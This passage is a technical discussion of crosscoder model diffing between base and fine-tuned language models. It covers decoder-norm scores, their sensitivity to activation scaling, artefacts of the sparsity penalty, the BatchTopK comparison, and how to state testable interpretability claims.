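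These cosines may exaggerate the agreement somewhat. Minder and colleagues gave both models' decoders the same initial weights, so a feature that training barely changed would have a high cosine regardless of what the models learned. Starting the decoders from different random weights would show how much this matters.

Fine-tuning can also keep a direction but change the contexts in which it is active. In one crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which one feature was assigned only to the base model, the other was assigned only to the chat model, and their directions had a cosine above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. A cosine near 1 is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left a concept unchanged.

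### Decoder norms and the scale of the activations

If a feature matters only to model B, its direction for A should shrink to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions. As Minder and colleagues write it, the score is

Δ = ½ [1 + (|d_jᴮ| − |d_jᴬ|) / max(|d_jᴬ|, |d_jᴮ|)].

The score is 0 for a feature with no direction in B, 0.5 for a feature whose directions in A and B have equal lengths, and 1 for a feature with no direction in A. Minder and colleagues called features chat-only if they scored at least 0.9, shared if they scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if they scored at most 0.1. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues saw three clear clusters, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features exclusive to each model.

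The score depends on how each model's activations are scaled. If we multiply B's activations by c, B's decoder directions have to be c times longer to reconstruct them. For a feature with equally long directions at the start, this gives:

| Scale factor c | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | Shared, at the limit |
| 2 | 0.75 | None |
| 5 | 0.90 | Chat-only |

In a model with RMSNorm, rescaling the whole residual stream is a gauge transformation. We could therefore take two identical copies of a model, make one copy's stream five times larger, and get a crosscoder that labels every feature as exclusive to that copy.

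The effect also occurs in practice, though on a much smaller scale. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model had larger activations than the base model, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat side.

The usual remedy is to divide each model's activations by their typical length before training, as Lindsey and colleagues did for each layer in an experiment on a single model. This removes an arbitrary scale, but it also changes what "stronger" means. Suppose fine-tuning adds one large new component that doubles the typical length of B's activations and changes nothing else. After normalisation, every old feature appears half as strong in B, with a score of 0.25. Measuring a feature's effect on the output avoids this problem. For example, one can remove the feature from each model and compare how much the log odds of a refusal change.

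Decoder norms can also mislead about which layers drive a feature's activity. *fmxcoders*, a paper on crosscoders trained across the layers of one model, reports that decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, although on average only one or two layers drove each feature's activity. A large decoder norm at a layer shows that the feature helps to reconstruct that layer, but identifying the layers that activate the feature requires examining the encoder.

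### When the sparsity penalty makes a feature look new

Even with both models on the same scale, a crosscoder can give a shared feature a base direction of length zero. Minder and colleagues traced this to the sparsity penalty and identified two ways it happens.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose an active feature, with activity 1, adds a vector of length s to a model's activations. The decoder chooses a length a to minimise

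(s − a)² + λa,

which gives a = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature that contributes 2 in the chat model gets length 1.5, and one that contributes 0.4 in the base model gets length 0. Its score is then 1, although a fifth of the effect was already present before fine-tuning.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into one for each model. A single feature with activity 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. Two features, each with activity 1 and a direction of length 1 in only one model, also add 1 + 1 = 2. The reconstruction is the same too, so the training objective does not favor the shared version.

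This problem is separate from scaling. Rescaling the activations of a trained crosscoder never turns a nonzero length into zero, and normalising them before training doesn't remove the penalty. The two problems can interact during training, since larger base activations would make it easier for a feature to exceed the threshold λ/2.

Minder and colleagues tested for both failures by asking how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They took the feature's chat direction and activity and found the multiplier β that best fits the base activations:

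β_base = the β that minimises Σ |βf_j d_jᶜʰᵃᵗ − h_base|².

They computed β_chat in the same way and took the ratio β_base/β_chat, which is near 0 for a feature that is really specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both models. The ratio detects shrinkage when computed on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when computed on the reconstruction.

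They also trained a second crosscoder with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activities in each batch and puts no penalty on the decoder's lengths. A split feature uses two of these activities where a shared one would use one, so training favours the shared version.

Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time, and used activations from the middle of the network on web and chat text. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. The table gives the number of features with a score of at least 0.9 and the share of them that the test showed to be false (a ratio above 0.6).

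| Fine-tuned model | Penalty: number found | Penalty: false | BatchTopK: number found | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The paper lists the last two BatchTopK entries as 0% false, but BatchTopK found no features in either case, so the rate is undefined. On the Gemma chat model, 301 of BatchTopK's features had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the penalty version, so BatchTopK was not simply more cautious.

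A causal test supports this. Minder and colleagues added features to the base activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. They split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features in half by score. Over the nine early tokens, the higher-scoring half reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50%, and the lower-scoring half by 6%. With the penalty version, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

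Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active unusually often and to respond to several unrelated things. False attribution may also partly explain this. In Minder and colleagues' penalty crosscoder, the features with the worst ratios were also the hardest to interpret.

The test assumes a shared frame, because it fits a chat direction to base activations. If the base model's stream were randomly rotated, β_base would be close to zero for almost every feature, and the test would wrongly classify those features as chat-specific. The test also depends on scale. If the chat activations are c times larger, a fully shared feature gets a ratio of 1/c instead of 1. Minder and colleagues calibrated the ratios against features known to be shared, which guards against a moderate difference in scale. Applying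 the test to two separately trained models would require fitting an alignment map first.

Their results come from the middle layers of fairly small models. They also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that it now uses in different contexts.

### How much an unstated frame matters

One could reasonably object that this caution seldom changes a conclusion. In practice, most comparisons are between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and the identity map usually works for these. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, angles within each model don't depend on the frame. The axes of Pythia models also partly match, which suggests that training makes separate models somewhat alike. Requiring a fitted map everywhere could even do harm, because a flexible map can add a lot by itself.

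The opposing argument is that nobody can check a claim that doesn't state its frame. Suppose one group reports that fine-tuning made a feature 40% stronger, and another reports that it made the feature 10% weaker. If the fine-tuned model's activations are 1.56 times as long as the original's and only the second group normalised them, both reports are correct, since 1.4/1.56 = 0.90. Unless the groups state their units, readers can't tell whether they disagree about the model.

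The objection is strongest when the fine-tuning run is short, the effect is large and the measurement is invariant under the layer's symmetry group. In that case, it is enough to state that both models use the base model's frame and to report the result of a drift test. The objection is weak for separately trained models, values inside attention heads, comparisons of strength and small differences in cosine. In these cases a different frame or unit could reverse the conclusion, so a claim that doesn't state which it uses isn't yet specific enough to be right or wrong.

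### Three claims rewritten

A testable claim specifies the layer, the inputs, the symmetry group, the frame or map, the unit and a held-out test. The numbers in these examples are invented.

"Fine-tuning doubled the strength of the refusal feature" has no unit, and it could rest on nothing more than a ratio of decoder norms. A better version would be:

> We compared the base and chat models after block 13, at the last token of 2,000 requests. Both use RMSNorm, so each stream is defined only up to a rotation or reflection and an overall scale. We used the base model's frame for both, because a fitted rotation reduced the error on new text only from 9% to 8%. The average component along the base model's refusal direction, as a share of each model's typical activation length, was 0.05 in the base model and 0.10 in the chat model. On 500 new requests, removing this component lowered the log odds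 of a refusal by 0.6 in the base model and 1.3 in the chat model.

"Models A and B represent truth differently, because their truth directions have a cosine of 0.02" compares two separately trained models in unrelated frames, where a cosine near zero is what one would expect either way. With a map, the conclusion might be the opposite:

> We compared A after block 16 with B after block 20, at the last token of 4,000 statements. With RMSNorm, each model's stream can be rotated or reflected independently, so we fitted a Procrustes rotation from A to B on 20,000 unrelated sentences. We scaled all steering vectors so that they disturbed B's predictions on neutral text equally. On 1,000 new statements, A's truth direction, rotated into B's coordinates, raised B's log odds of answering "true" 70% as much as B's own direction did. The figure was 5% when we fitted the rotation on shuffled pairs.

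"Neuron 1,721 detects French in both models" would be a reasonable claim about a model and its descendant. For two models trained from different seeds, the shared number is a coincidence, and the claim needs a matching:

> We compared the GELU layers in block 6 of two models, A and B, trained from different seeds. The symmetry group of this layer contains only permutations, so we matched the neurons one to one by the correlation of their activations over a million tokens in ten languages. Neuron 1,721 in A matched neuron 88 in B. On 200,000 new tokens their activations had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for a matching fitted on shuffled tokens. Either of these two neurons alone distinguished French from the other nine languages with over 90% balanced accuracy.
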